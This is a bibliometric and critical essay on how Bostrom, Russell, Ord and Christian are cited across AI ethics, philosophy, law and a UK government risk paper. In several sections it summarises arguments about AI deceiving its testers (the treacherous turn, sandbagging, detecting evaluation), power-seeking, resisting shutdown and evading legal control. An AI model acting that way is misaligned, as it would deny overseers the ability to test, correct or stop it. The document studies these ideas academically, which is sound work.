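We can learn little about *Superintelligence* itself from this class. Only 20% of the papers' references are to items in the database. The average paper has 34 references, so about seven are to indexed items and the other 27 to books, reports, web pages and anything else Web of Science doesn't index. If KTH grouped papers by the links between indexed items, as such classifications usually do, all 283 papers could have cited Bostrom's book without affecting the result. Some are also too old to have cited it, including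 one of the ten most central articles, which dates from 2009.

### Who AI ethicists cite

The AI ethics literature is larger and more scattered. In *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) found articles on the subject in 199 of the 254 Web of Science categories, with the most in computer science, business, medicine and law. They mapped topics, journals and institutions instead of cited works, so they could not have ranked any of the four books. They also collected their data on 14 October 2020, in the same month that Christian's book came out.

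*Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2025) ranks cited authors. Qiu, Cheng and Huang took 6,084 journal articles from Web of Science, published between 2015 and 2025, whose titles, abstracts or keywords mention both artificial intelligence and ethics. They used the program CiteSpace to find which authors these articles cite together.

| Author, as listed | Citations | Centrality | First year |
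|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi L | 479 | 0.48 | 2018 |
| Jobin A | 337 | 0.27 | 2020 |
| Bostrom N | 245 | 0.81 | 2015 |
| Dwivedi YK | 237 | 0.15 | 2022 |
| Russell S | 212 | 0.02 | 2019 |
| Hagendorff T | 206 | 0.51 | 2021 |
| Mittelstadt B | 164 | 0.06 | 2020 |
| Mittelstadt BD | 97 | 0.73 | 2018 |

Bostrom ranks third by citations and Russell fifth, so AI ethicists evidently know of both. If each citation comes from a different article, about 4% of the articles cite Bostrom, about 3.5% cite Russell and about 8% cite Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who helped write European guidelines for AI. Neither Ord nor Christian is among the top twenty authors, who each have at least 97 citations.

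These citation counts are for authors, not books. Qiu and colleagues write that *Superintelligence* has 245 citations, but this is the total for everything by Bostrom that the articles cite, which could include the survey of AI experts and a well-known chapter on the ethics of AI that Bostrom wrote with Yudkowsky. The book's own count must be lower unless the articles cite nothing else by Bostrom. Russell's 212 is even harder to interpret, because the textbook that Russell wrote with Norvig is a standard reference, and an article on chatbots in nursing could well cite it for a definition of AI. Some of the 212 citations are surely for *Human Compatible*, but the table doesn't show how many.

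The ranking is also less reliable than it looks. Brent Mittelstadt, who works on data ethics, appears twice, with and without a middle initial. The two entries add up to 261, which would put Mittelstadt ahead of Bostrom unless many articles cite both forms of the name. Qiu and colleagues also report 256 citations for the European Commission's guidelines but omit the Commission from their table. Correcting both problems could move Bostrom to fifth.

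Bostrom's centrality of 0.81 is the highest in the table. Centrality measures how often an author lies on the shortest route between two others in the network, so a high value suggests someone who connects separate groups. Bostrom may connect philosophers who write about machine minds with people who write about regulation. But Mittelstadt scores 0.73 under one spelling and 0.06 under another that differs only by a middle initial, so the measure shouldn't be relied on heavily. Bostrom is also the only author in the top twenty whose first year is 2015, when the data begin, and an author cited throughout the period has had more chances to link old topics with new ones.

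Qiu and colleagues sort the authors into 16 clusters but don't say which one contains Bostrom or Russell. They don't mention any of the four books when they discuss individual works. The works they single out include one by Eric Topol on medicine, a study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of racial bias in a health care algorithm, the survey of ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and others, and *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's popular book on the harm that algorithms do. O'Neil's inclusion shows that CiteSpace can detect a trade book if enough people cite it in a short time. Christian writes about some of the same topics, so his absence is a little surprising.

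Citations of *Superintelligence* may be split across its editions, and the data on individual works show other signs of poor quality. Qiu and colleagues report "the general notion of artificial intelligence", a concept rather than a document, as the most cited document. The absence of the four books from this part of the study is therefore only weak evidence that AI ethicists seldom cite them.

The subjects of the 6,084 articles suggest why the books might be marginal. The twenty most important keywords include "health", "care" and "higher education", but not "existential risk", "superintelligence" or "AI safety". The journals that published the most articles include *BMJ Open*, with 98, and the medical journal *Cureus*, with 76. A doctor checking whether a diagnostic program treats patients fairly has little use for an argument about machines taking over the world.

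Artificial intelligence is the leading Web of Science category in the study, with 562 articles, but up to 44% of these come from two journals that mostly discuss what AI means for people and for philosophy. *AI & Society* published 220 articles and *Minds and Machines* published 28. The category's lead is therefore weaker evidence of a technical core than Qiu and colleagues take it to be.

### Where the books don't appear

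Bostrom, Russell, Ord and Christian seem to be absent from the neighbouring field of information ethics. In *Information Ethics in Light of Bibliometric Analyses*, Steinerová and Ondrišová (2024) studied 469 publications from 1988 to 2023 and mapped the 41 authors with at least 15 citations. They discuss the field's two leading figures, Floridi and Rafael Capurro, as well as pioneers of computer ethics and philosophers as distant from the subject as Kant and Foucault, but they don't mention any of the four.

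Bostrom's absence from the map is weak evidence that information ethicists are less interested in him than AI ethicists are. Of the 469 publications, 200 appeared before 2013, too early to cite any of the four books. If 4% of the remaining 269 cited Bostrom, as in AI ethics, he would have about 11 citations, below the threshold of 15.

Superintelligence has a recognised place in AI ethics, but an author can discuss it without citing Bostrom's book, which made the topic famous. *AI Ethics* (Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper in a business analytics journal, surveys two decades of research. It describes three phases: early incubation, attempts to give machines human-like qualities, and work on building AI around human needs. It lists superintelligence among seven key issues for the field, alongside privacy, fairness and transparency.

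The choice of database also affects these results. Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, compared Web of Science with Scopus and concluded that Web of Science covers ethics better, while Scopus is better for health sciences and current technology. Qiu and colleagues used Web of Science, as did Steinerová and Ondrišová, so their maps probably show philosophers somewhat more prominently than Scopus-based maps would.

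Qiu and colleagues also left out everything that Web of Science doesn't classify as an article, which removes most conference papers. This hardly matters in medicine or law, but machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. A machine learning paper that cites Bostrom or Russell would therefore usually be missing from the study, even if it discusses ethics at length.

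## How philosophers and ethicists use the books

Citation rankings show that AI ethicists cite Bostrom and Russell, but not how they use the books. This section draws on fewer than twenty chosen texts, most of them about AI risk, so it can show how philosophers use the four books but not how often. In these texts, *Superintelligence* receives the most sustained criticism, followed by Russell's reliance on human preferences. The texts mostly cite *The Precipice* for a definition or a claim about which risks are largest, and none of them disputes *The Alignment Problem*.

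### The treacherous turn and the problem of evil

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's treacherous turn to sceptical theism, a reply to a well-known argument against the existence of God. According to that argument, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't, and God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem to" to "probably doesn't". They argue that people know so little about what goods are possible that failing to see a reason for the suffering is no evidence that there isn't one.

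Bostrom's critics take a similar step when they suggest keeping a new AI in a closed, simulated environment and letting it out only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answers that a dangerous AI would behave well in order to get out, and might even fail the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. Here too, he appeals to the limits of human understanding to block the step from how things seem to how they are.

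This kind of scepticism is hard to limit. A sceptical theist who finds an injured child in the woods can't rule out that the child's suffering serves a greater good, and so seems to have no clear reason to help. Likewise, if an AI can hide its abilities, nobody can rule out that one is already doing so. Danaher's examples are Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a computer that won a television quiz. He offers two possible conclusions without choosing between them. Either this is absurd, and Bostrom should drop or weaken the idea of the treacherous turn, or Bostrom is right, and people should be far more worried than even he is and should stop all AI research now.

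A defender of Bostrom can reply that tests may still be useful even if they are weak evidence. Suppose that half of all new AIs are safe, and that safe AIs always pass. Unsafe AIs always pass if they try to deceive the testers, and pass 10% of the time otherwise. If no unsafe AI is deceptive, a pass raises the probability that an AI is safe from 50% to 91%. If half of the unsafe ones are deceptive, a pass raises it to 65%. If all of them are, the probability stays at 50%.

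Danaher considers this milder reading but thinks Bostrom meant something stronger, partly because Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to object to several safety proposals. The milder reading is still enough for Bostrom's practical purposes, because few people would release a superintelligence with a one in three chance of being unsafe.

Danaher's article clearly engages with Bostrom's work, since it is entirely about one of his arguments. It would be easy to file under the wrong discipline, because Danaher was a lecturer in law and the article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, which Web of Science classes as artificial intelligence.

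### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard case for existential risk to two premises:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end.

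They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them as a result. An AI that surpassed people at everything should be able to do the same, so the second premise looks doubtful.

Now suppose both are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but isn't dangerous, because it only handles positions on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon quote Russell's version of this point, that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". They then ask why an AI that can think about being turned off couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

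Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could consider changing its goal but would judge the change by the goal it already has. For example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its present one. An exception would be if a stronger AI offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips to switch.

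Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, treats the Go player the same way. If "utility" means games won, then "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for that AI, and greater intelligence makes it better at avoiding false beliefs. All of this reasoning serves a goal, so instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

The reply works as long as "better" always means "better by the AI's own standard". Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, could undermine it. If such truths exist and any mind that grasps them will act on them, a very intelligent AI might give up its goal of making paperclips. Danaher expresses some sympathy for this idea in a footnote. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore raises an old question in ethics, whether knowing what is right is enough to make someone do it,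 and human history suggests that it often isn't.

### A survey of the case for catastrophe

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the wider debate for the journal *Philosophy Compass*. They set out the argument that AI systems will seek power in four steps:

1. Power is useful for many different goals, so many AI systems would want it.
2. They might get it by being cleverer than people or by being very numerous, since copying software is cheap. People might also simply hand it over.
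3. AI systems competing with people for resources and influence could do catastrophic harm.
4. Developers might deploy such systems anyway, because of competition or because the systems had seemed safe in testing.

They cite *Superintelligence* at the last three steps and Bostrom's 2012 article at the first. They also argue against Bostrom's theses. Peter Salib, for example, argues that an AI might not want to improve itself, because it would face the same alignment problem that people do and couldn't be sure of controlling its improved successor.

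Another comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a long response to Bostrom's book, he complains that Bostrom shows terrible outcomes to be possible and then discusses them as if they were likely. He also argues, much as Garfinkel does about aeroplanes, that designers' intentions and training will limit the goals an AI can have. Both of Bostrom's theses could then be true of goals in general but irrelevant to the systems people actually build. Bales and colleagues take this seriously and advise both sides to look more closely at the goals future systems are likely to have. They add that if AI goals could be almost anything, someone should explain why.

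The survey's most original criticism concerns the intelligence explosion. Bostrom suggests that the speed at which AI improves equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving it, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard further improvement is). Once AI systems do most of the research themselves, the effort grows with their intelligence. Writing *I* for intelligence, *R* for recalcitrance and *k* for a constant, this gives:

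d*I*/d*t* = *kI*/*R*

If *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly the problems get harder.

Bales and colleagues ask whether the equation is meaningful. It assumes that one system can be 10% more intelligent than another. But perhaps we can only rank minds by intelligence, without saying by how much they differ, in which case "in proportion to" makes no sense. Defenders can replace intelligence with something easier to measure, such as skill at designing AI systems. They also need the proportion to hold only until AI far surpasses people. Bales and colleagues find neither side fully convincing.

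The survey's reference list also includes *Human Compatible*, although the text never mentions it. A database would still count this as a citation.

### From wanting power to taking over

Recent work concentrates on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. The case for existential risk needs the third claim, but Bostrom's formulation, which Thorstad quotes from the 2012 article, covers only the first two.

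Even the step from the first claim to the second is doubtful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other people's welfare matters too.

Defenders might say that AI systems will lack such scruples. Thorstad quotes Russell's example from *Human Compatible*, in which a machine told to find a quick cure for cancer gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model far from the best available by then, and it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that modern systems won't take instructions as literally as Russell's machine. But a treacherous AI would give the same answer, so Thorstad's evidence has the weakness Danaher described.

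Thorstad also criticises a mathematical version of the thesis by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who prove that most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open. For example, an agent might value being switched off at 3, each of two outcomes in a left-hand room at 2, and each of two outcomes in a right-hand room at 1. It will choose to switch itself off. But swapping the 3 with any of the other four values makes the agent go into one of the rooms instead. More swaps favour staying on simply because the agent stays on in more of the outcomes.

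Thorstad replies that counting swaps doesn't tell us what values an agent is likely to have. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was never close to having those numbers reversed. If we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, the same method also leads to the silly conclusion that most agents will prefer to count sheep for ever.

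*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to an earlier version of these objections, and to similar ones by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. It describes them as mainly negative, since they find a lack of support for the thesis but don't show that it is false. That seems fair. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail, and whether a trained AI could easily have ended up with worse values is partly a question about training, which Turner's model leaves out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also treat the thesis as unsettled in *AI Survival Stories*.

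Some philosophers use Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a starting point for further research. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists it among examples of threat modelling, which spells out how a catastrophe could happen. The institute also asks for mathematical models of how advanced AI systems would behave, and equally welcomes arguments for and against the risks.

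### Are human preferences the right target?

Ethicists are more interested in Russell's proposed solution than in his warnings. He proposes a machine that learns what people prefer and helps them get it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) takes from Russell a definition of value alignment and the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind, then considers whether AI could learn values from large amounts of data about people.

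The trouble is that someone still has to decide whose behaviour to include. Should the machine learn from sociopaths? More fundamentally, people's choices show what they do, and they may be wrong about what they ought to do. Gabriel would rather look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept on reflection. (For the danger of powerful optimisers, the article cites "Bostrom 2016", presumably the paperback of *Superintelligence*, so this is also one of the citations that a database could easily lose.)

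*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Russell as a supporter of aligning AI with human preferences and notes that most alignment research has considered only one person instructing the AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes "an emerging consensus" that revealed preferences, those shown by people's choices, are not enough. People click on things that do them no good. They may also be misinformed, want to harm others, or have learned to want only what they think they can get.

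The most thorough criticism is by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They challenge four assumptions:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- Aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

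The first assumption matters for any machine that learns by watching people. Researchers often assume that a person chooses option *c* with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U* is how much the person values the option and *β* is how reliably they choose what they value. Someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, with *β* = 1, will choose tea about 73% of the time. So will someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 but tends to choose what they like less (*β* = −1). An observer can't tell from their choices alone which of them prefers tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem.

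Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that Russell had already listed many of the difficulties, including antisocial preferences, changing preferences, and the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. A defender can add that Russell's machine is supposed to remain uncertain about what people prefer, so it can ask before it acts. This helps it learn their preferences but doesn't answer the objection that preferences are the wrong target, because a machine that is uncertain whether someone wants tea or coffee may still have the fixed goal of satisfying their preferences.

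Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on the norms. Russell's argument about the off switch would probably still hold, because a machine unsure which norms applied would also have a reason to accept correction.

The debate continues in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which objects that methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. The paper traces the picture of a rational agent behind these methods to Russell's 1995 textbook with Norvig. Russell wrote *Human Compatible* to criticise the standard way of building AI, but the paper argues that his proposed replacement keeps one of its main faults. It criticises a whole research tradition, of which the book is only one part.

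### What philosophers take from *The Precipice*

Philosophers writing about AI tend to mention Ord only briefly. Bales and colleagues mention *The Precipice* once, in a list of works by people who fear an AI catastrophe. Müller and Cannon mention it in a note on the difference between existential and catastrophic risk. When they discuss how to think about very unlikely disasters, they cite a 2010 paper Ord co-wrote instead of the book.

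Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes more use of *The Precipice*, taking its definition of an existential catastrophe from Ord. The definition is a small but necessary part of the argument, because the answer to Carlsmith's question depends on what counts as such a catastrophe. It is also open to dispute. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* asks who "we" are when philosophers say that AI may kill us all, and whether "we" could include superintelligent machines. If so, "we" might survive in a future without biological humans.

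Thorstad uses *The Precipice* in a debate about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists often stress preventing extinction, and Thorstad cites Ord among those who consider AI the leading risk this century. If the case for AI risk is weak, the case for putting the far future ahead of poverty or global health becomes weaker too.

Ord's estimate of total existential risk depends heavily on his estimate for AI. He puts the total at one in six and AI at one in ten, which leaves about 7% for everything else if the risks are independent. Cutting the AI estimate to one in a hundred would halve the total, to one in twelve. A longtermist could reasonably answer that a one in twelve chance of existential catastrophe is still a very good reason to act.

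All of these examples are about AI because they were chosen for that reason. AI is the main subject of only about one in eight of the works that PhilArchive lists as citing *The Precipice*, so a philosopher's citation of Ord is poor evidence of interest in AI.

### Christian's absence

Häggström cites *The Alignment Problem* once, as "a popular account" of AI alignment, next to two technical overviews. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists it as a reference. Neither citation suggests that philosophers debate the book's claims.

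Three of the texts above are especially useful for comparison because they came out after all four books and deal with the general case for AI risk.

| Citing text | *Superintelligence* | *Human Compatible* | *The Precipice* | *The Alignment Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | Criticism | Criticism | Passing mention | Not cited |
| Bales and colleagues | Premise and criticism | In the reference list only | Passing mention | Not cited |
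| Thorstad | Criticism | Criticism | Premise | Not cited |

Some of these labels are debatable. Thorstad, for example, mainly targets the thesis in Bostrom's 2012 article and cites his book alongside other versions of the argument. The journal *Ratio* received Müller and Cannon's paper in January 2021, three months after Christian's book appeared, so they had little time to use it. Bales and colleagues had more than three years, and Thorstad had more than five.

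Philosophers have worked mostly on Bostrom's arguments: the treacherous turn, the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the intelligence explosion. They have also debated Russell's preference-based solution, but in these texts they use Ord's claims about AI without examining them. The type of book probably explains much of the difference. Danaher, Müller and Cannon, and Thorstad all break an argument into premises and look for the weak one, which is easy to do with Bostrom's theses. Christian mainly reports what happened with other people's systems, so a philosopher disputing one of those cases would probably go to the original study.

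## How law, government reports and social science use the books

Philosophers mostly ask whether the arguments in these books are sound. Lawyers and officials are more likely to ask what follows if they are, and some social scientists ask why so many people find them convincing. This section draws on a few texts and their references, so it shows how people in these fields use the books but not how often. The legal texts cite *Superintelligence* mainly for its definition of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites none of the four books. A UK government paper on the risks of advanced AI also cites none of them, although several of Bostrom's and Russell's ideas appear in it.

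### Telling policymakers not to worry

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017), a guide to the policy questions that AI raises. *Why AI Won't Take Over the Earth*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, quotes the passage on superintelligence from a draft that was circulating in August 2017. In it, Calo writes that claims of a coming AI apocalypse come almost exclusively from people like Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom, who "possess no formal training in the field". Calo adds that prominent AI researchers have "convincingly challenged" the thesis of *Superintelligence* on several grounds.

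The second point concerns whether Bostrom's thesis is true, so this is more than a passing mention, although the objections are other people's. The first point doesn't address any step in Bostrom's argument, but it was still a reasonable thing to tell policymakers, who can't check every technical claim and have to decide whom to trust.

Anyone who dismissed the worry about AI in 2017 because of who held it should have taken it more seriously by 2023. Stuart Russell, who certainly had the relevant training, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of neural networks, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

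Much of the guide is about problems that Calo considers more pressing. One is how safe a driverless car has to be. "Safer than humans" is ambiguous, because it could mean safer than an unaided driver or one with the latest safety features, and safer on average or in all conditions. Calo also asks who should certify a robot surgeon, and whether the police are carrying out a search when software scans everyone's data and shows a person only the suspicious cases.

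These questions don't depend on whether machines will outthink people, so someone who accepted Bostrom's whole argument would still need to answer them. The practical disagreement is therefore about how to divide limited attention.

### Superintelligence as a premise

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, is more willing to reason from Bostrom's starting point. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), he asks whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, as it treats companies. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Supporters of the idea usually want someone to blame when an AI does harm, or someone to reward when it invents or creates something.

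Chesterman finds neither reason good enough to make AI systems legal persons. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim damages from the car, which may own nothing. An AI also doesn't need the promise of a patent to invent things. Most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but Chesterman argues that they should hold owners, users and manufacturers responsible instead.

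Near the end of the article, Chesterman discusses superintelligence as a possible third reason for granting legal personality. He takes the definition from Bostrom's book and says that such a machine is at least conceivable within a century. The supporting footnote cites a survey by Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who used Bostrom's definition even though he thinks the danger is exaggerated. Etzioni asked 80 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. None said within ten years, six said in 10 to 25 years, 54 said in more than 25 years and 20 said never.

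The article then describes two ways to make a superintelligence safe. One is to control it, for instance with a kill switch, and a footnote here cites a range of pages in *Superintelligence*. But a machine with a purpose may prevent people from using the switch. The other is to give it goals that people can live with, such as satisfying human preferences, for which Chesterman cites *Human Compatible*. The same footnote also cites, for comparison, Bostrom's suggestion that an AI should aim for what people would have wanted after long thought.

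Chesterman writes that, to a lawyer, teaching a machine to respect human values sounds much like bringing it into a legal system, since one function of law is to educate the people who live under it. He suggests that treating AI systems as legal persons early on might encourage a later superintelligence to respect people in return. He admits that there is no guarantee of this and calls the idea more a thought experiment than a policy proposal.

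Both books therefore supply premises for a side argument, and the article's main conclusion would stand without the discussion of superintelligence. A passing mention can also change the sense of a source. Chesterman cites Danaher's article to support the claim that a superintelligence could deceive people, but Danaher's main point was that this idea may have absurd consequences.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a draft chapter for a book on law and superintelligence, returns to the subject. It reuses material from the 2020 article, so the two aren't independent evidence of interest among lawyers, but it gives superintelligence a much larger role. Licences, fines and liability work only if the state can enforce them, so they would be useless against a machine that could foresee and block every attempt to restrain it. Chesterman considers several responses, including a ban on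 self-aware or self-replicating machines and a limited status that would let an AI act for people but never in its own name.

The chapter's discussion of superintelligence cites Bostrom's book in only one footnote, again for the definition. Chesterman also describes the paperclip maximiser, a machine that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible, and names Bostrom as the author of the example. But the footnote cites the wrong book, Russell's *Human Compatible*, along with an essay on existentialism. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the example appears one footnote earlier, attached to a more general sentence. A program that sorted citations by the nearest sentence would therefore wrongly list Russell as lawyers' source for the example.

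### An article on superintelligence that doesn't cite *Superintelligence*

Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, starts with AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision. A company founder might set three of them to work. One might breach websites' terms of use while collecting market data, another might copy a patented invention while designing a product, and the third might exaggerate the company's prospects in a pitch to investors. All three could do things that would be illegal if a person did them, so in practice they are subject to law, whatever their formal status.

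Kolt argues that agents will also use the law, by making contracts and going to court, and will help write and enforce it. In 2023 a city in Brazil passed an ordinance that an AI had drafted. An agent involved in making or enforcing rules for AI could make them easier on itself.

A superintelligent AI would make all this harder. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about punishment. That approach fails if nobody can punish the AI. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an alternative, in which those subject to the law accept it as a standard for their own conduct. An AI that did so would obey even when nobody was watching. But Kolt points out that such an AI would be hard to tell from one that behaved well in tests and broke the law in ways people couldn't detect.

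Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, but none of the article's 123 footnotes cites *Superintelligence* or any of the other three books. For the idea of superintelligence, Kolt cites the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and older futurists such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. For the difficulty of testing, Kolt, writing in 2026, cites a 2025 experiment which found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Bostrom had only a thought experiment to offer when he described the problem in 2014.

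Despite the missing citation, Kolt's article has links to people who worry about AI risk. Its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, both major supporters of AI safety research. Someone who works in that field may find the basic ideas too familiar to need a source.

The table lists what each legal text uses the books for.

| Legal text | Book | Purpose of the citation | Use |
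|---|---|---|---|
| Calo, 2017 draft | *Superintelligence* | The thesis that AI threatens humanity | Criticism |
| Chesterman, 2020 | *Superintelligence* | Definition of superintelligence | Premise |
| Chesterman, 2020 | *Superintelligence* | Methods of control | Passing mention |
| Chesterman, 2020 | *Superintelligence* | A goal people would choose after long thought | Passing mention |
| Chesterman, 2020 | *Human Compatible* | Tying an AI's goals to human preferences | Premise |
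| Chesterman, 2026 | *Superintelligence* | Definition of superintelligence | Premise |
| Chesterman, 2026 | *Human Compatible* | The paperclip example | Passing mention |
| Kolt, 2026 | None | | |

Neither *The Precipice* nor *The Alignment Problem* appears in the 2020 article or in Kolt's. Their absence from the 2020 article means little, because it came out a few months after Ord's book and a month before Christian's, but Kolt had more than five years to read both.

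The footnotes also show which of Russell's books an article cites. This matters because his high rank among authors cited in AI ethics could be due to *Human Compatible* or to his textbook with Norvig. Chesterman's 2020 article cites both, using the textbook for definitions of AI. Kolt cites only the textbook, for a definition of an AI agent, so a count by author would credit Russell with a citation from an article that never mentions *Human Compatible*. Two articles are too few to tell how common this is.

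### What long footnotes do to a count

Lawyers cite far more than most scholars. The 2020 article has 167 footnotes and Kolt's has 123 in 25 pages. Calo reaches footnote 121 by the 26th page of the published guide, which is nearly five a page. By comparison, the machine ethics papers that KTH grouped together have 34 references on average. (The comparison is rough, because one legal footnote can list half a dozen works and another may only point back to an earlier note.)

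Longer reference lists inflate a book's count because an author who cites 160 works is more likely to include any particular book than an author who cites 40. Repeated footnotes to the same book don't add to the count. Chesterman's 2020 article has three footnotes to *Superintelligence*, but a database that works properly counts it as one citing work.

Suppose that lawyers and machine learning researchers are equally interested in a book, in the sense that one in every 2,000 of their references is to it. If law articles have 160 references each and machine learning papers have 40, then a thousand of each would produce these citations:

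- Law: 1,000 × 160 ÷ 2,000 = 80
- Machine learning: 1,000 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 20

Interest in the books appears four times as high in law as in machine learning. The over-representation ratio doesn't correct for this, because it adjusts for how many publications a field produces but not for how many works each one cites. Dividing each citation by the length of the reference list it comes from would remove the difference. Law would score 80 ÷ 160 and machine learning 20 ÷ 40, which are both 0.5.

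Gaps in the databases, by contrast, can lower the count for law. Many American law reviews don't register DOIs for their articles, so a database that depends on Crossref can miss the articles or their footnotes. The count could be too high or too low, depending on which effect is larger.

### A government paper with the ideas but not the books

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* came out in 2023, the year the country hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science wrote it with help from more than 50 experts and noted that it was not a statement of government policy. It describes what the most capable AI systems could do, the risks they might pose and five scenarios for 2030.

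The paper cites none of the four books in its 189 references, but it contains several of their ideas. It describes three routes to catastrophe, one of which involves an AI that harms people in pursuing its goal and avoids being switched off. The officials also list warning signs, including an AI that behaves differently in training than in use, so that testers miss its harmful traits. In one of the 2030 scenarios, evaluators can't tell whether an AI is hiding something because it knows they are testing it. This is again very close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

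Russell's influence is easier to trace. The officials cite *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper that Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, when they discuss how to make sure that people can shut an AI down. The paper contains the mathematics behind the off-switch argument in *Human Compatible*, but a count of citations to the book would miss this use of its central idea.

The references are misnumbered at this point, so the second footnote on shutting down an AI leads to a paper about using GPT-4 for translation. A person will notice the mistake, but software that classifies citations by the surrounding sentence would file that paper under AI control.

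Bostrom's name appears twice in the references, both times as co-author of a survey of experts. Neither mention concerns *Superintelligence*. The officials cite this work only to support the statement that people have run many surveys since the 1970s about when AI might gain certain abilities, and they then warn that such surveys can have small or unrepresentative samples.

Commentators on AI policy have said that American official documents on catastrophic risk usually cite Bostrom, Ord or Russell, and have given the White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* as an early example. This is an informal impression about names rather than books. A search of the UK paper for "Bostrom" returns two results, which could easily lead a reader to the wrong conclusion.

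The officials seem to have left the books out because they wanted the latest debate more than its origins. The section on existential risk cites eight sources before it discusses ways to shut down an AI. Seven are from 2023 and one is from 2022, and they include a television interview, a newsletter and a post on the forum LessWrong. The officials could also have got the ideas from conversations, which would lead to a name in the acknowledgements but no citation. The experts the office thanks include Hinton, two researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the heads of several AI companies' research teams.

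### How unlikely is "highly unlikely"?

The officials also define existential risk differently from Ord, as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. Ord's definition would leave out a collapse from which humanity later recovered.

The summary says that the evidence is too weak to rule out an existential threat from AI, but that many experts see one as "highly unlikely". The UK government paper also reproduces a scale that British intelligence analysts use to assign probabilities to such phrases. On that scale, "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%, and "remote chance" means 5% or less.

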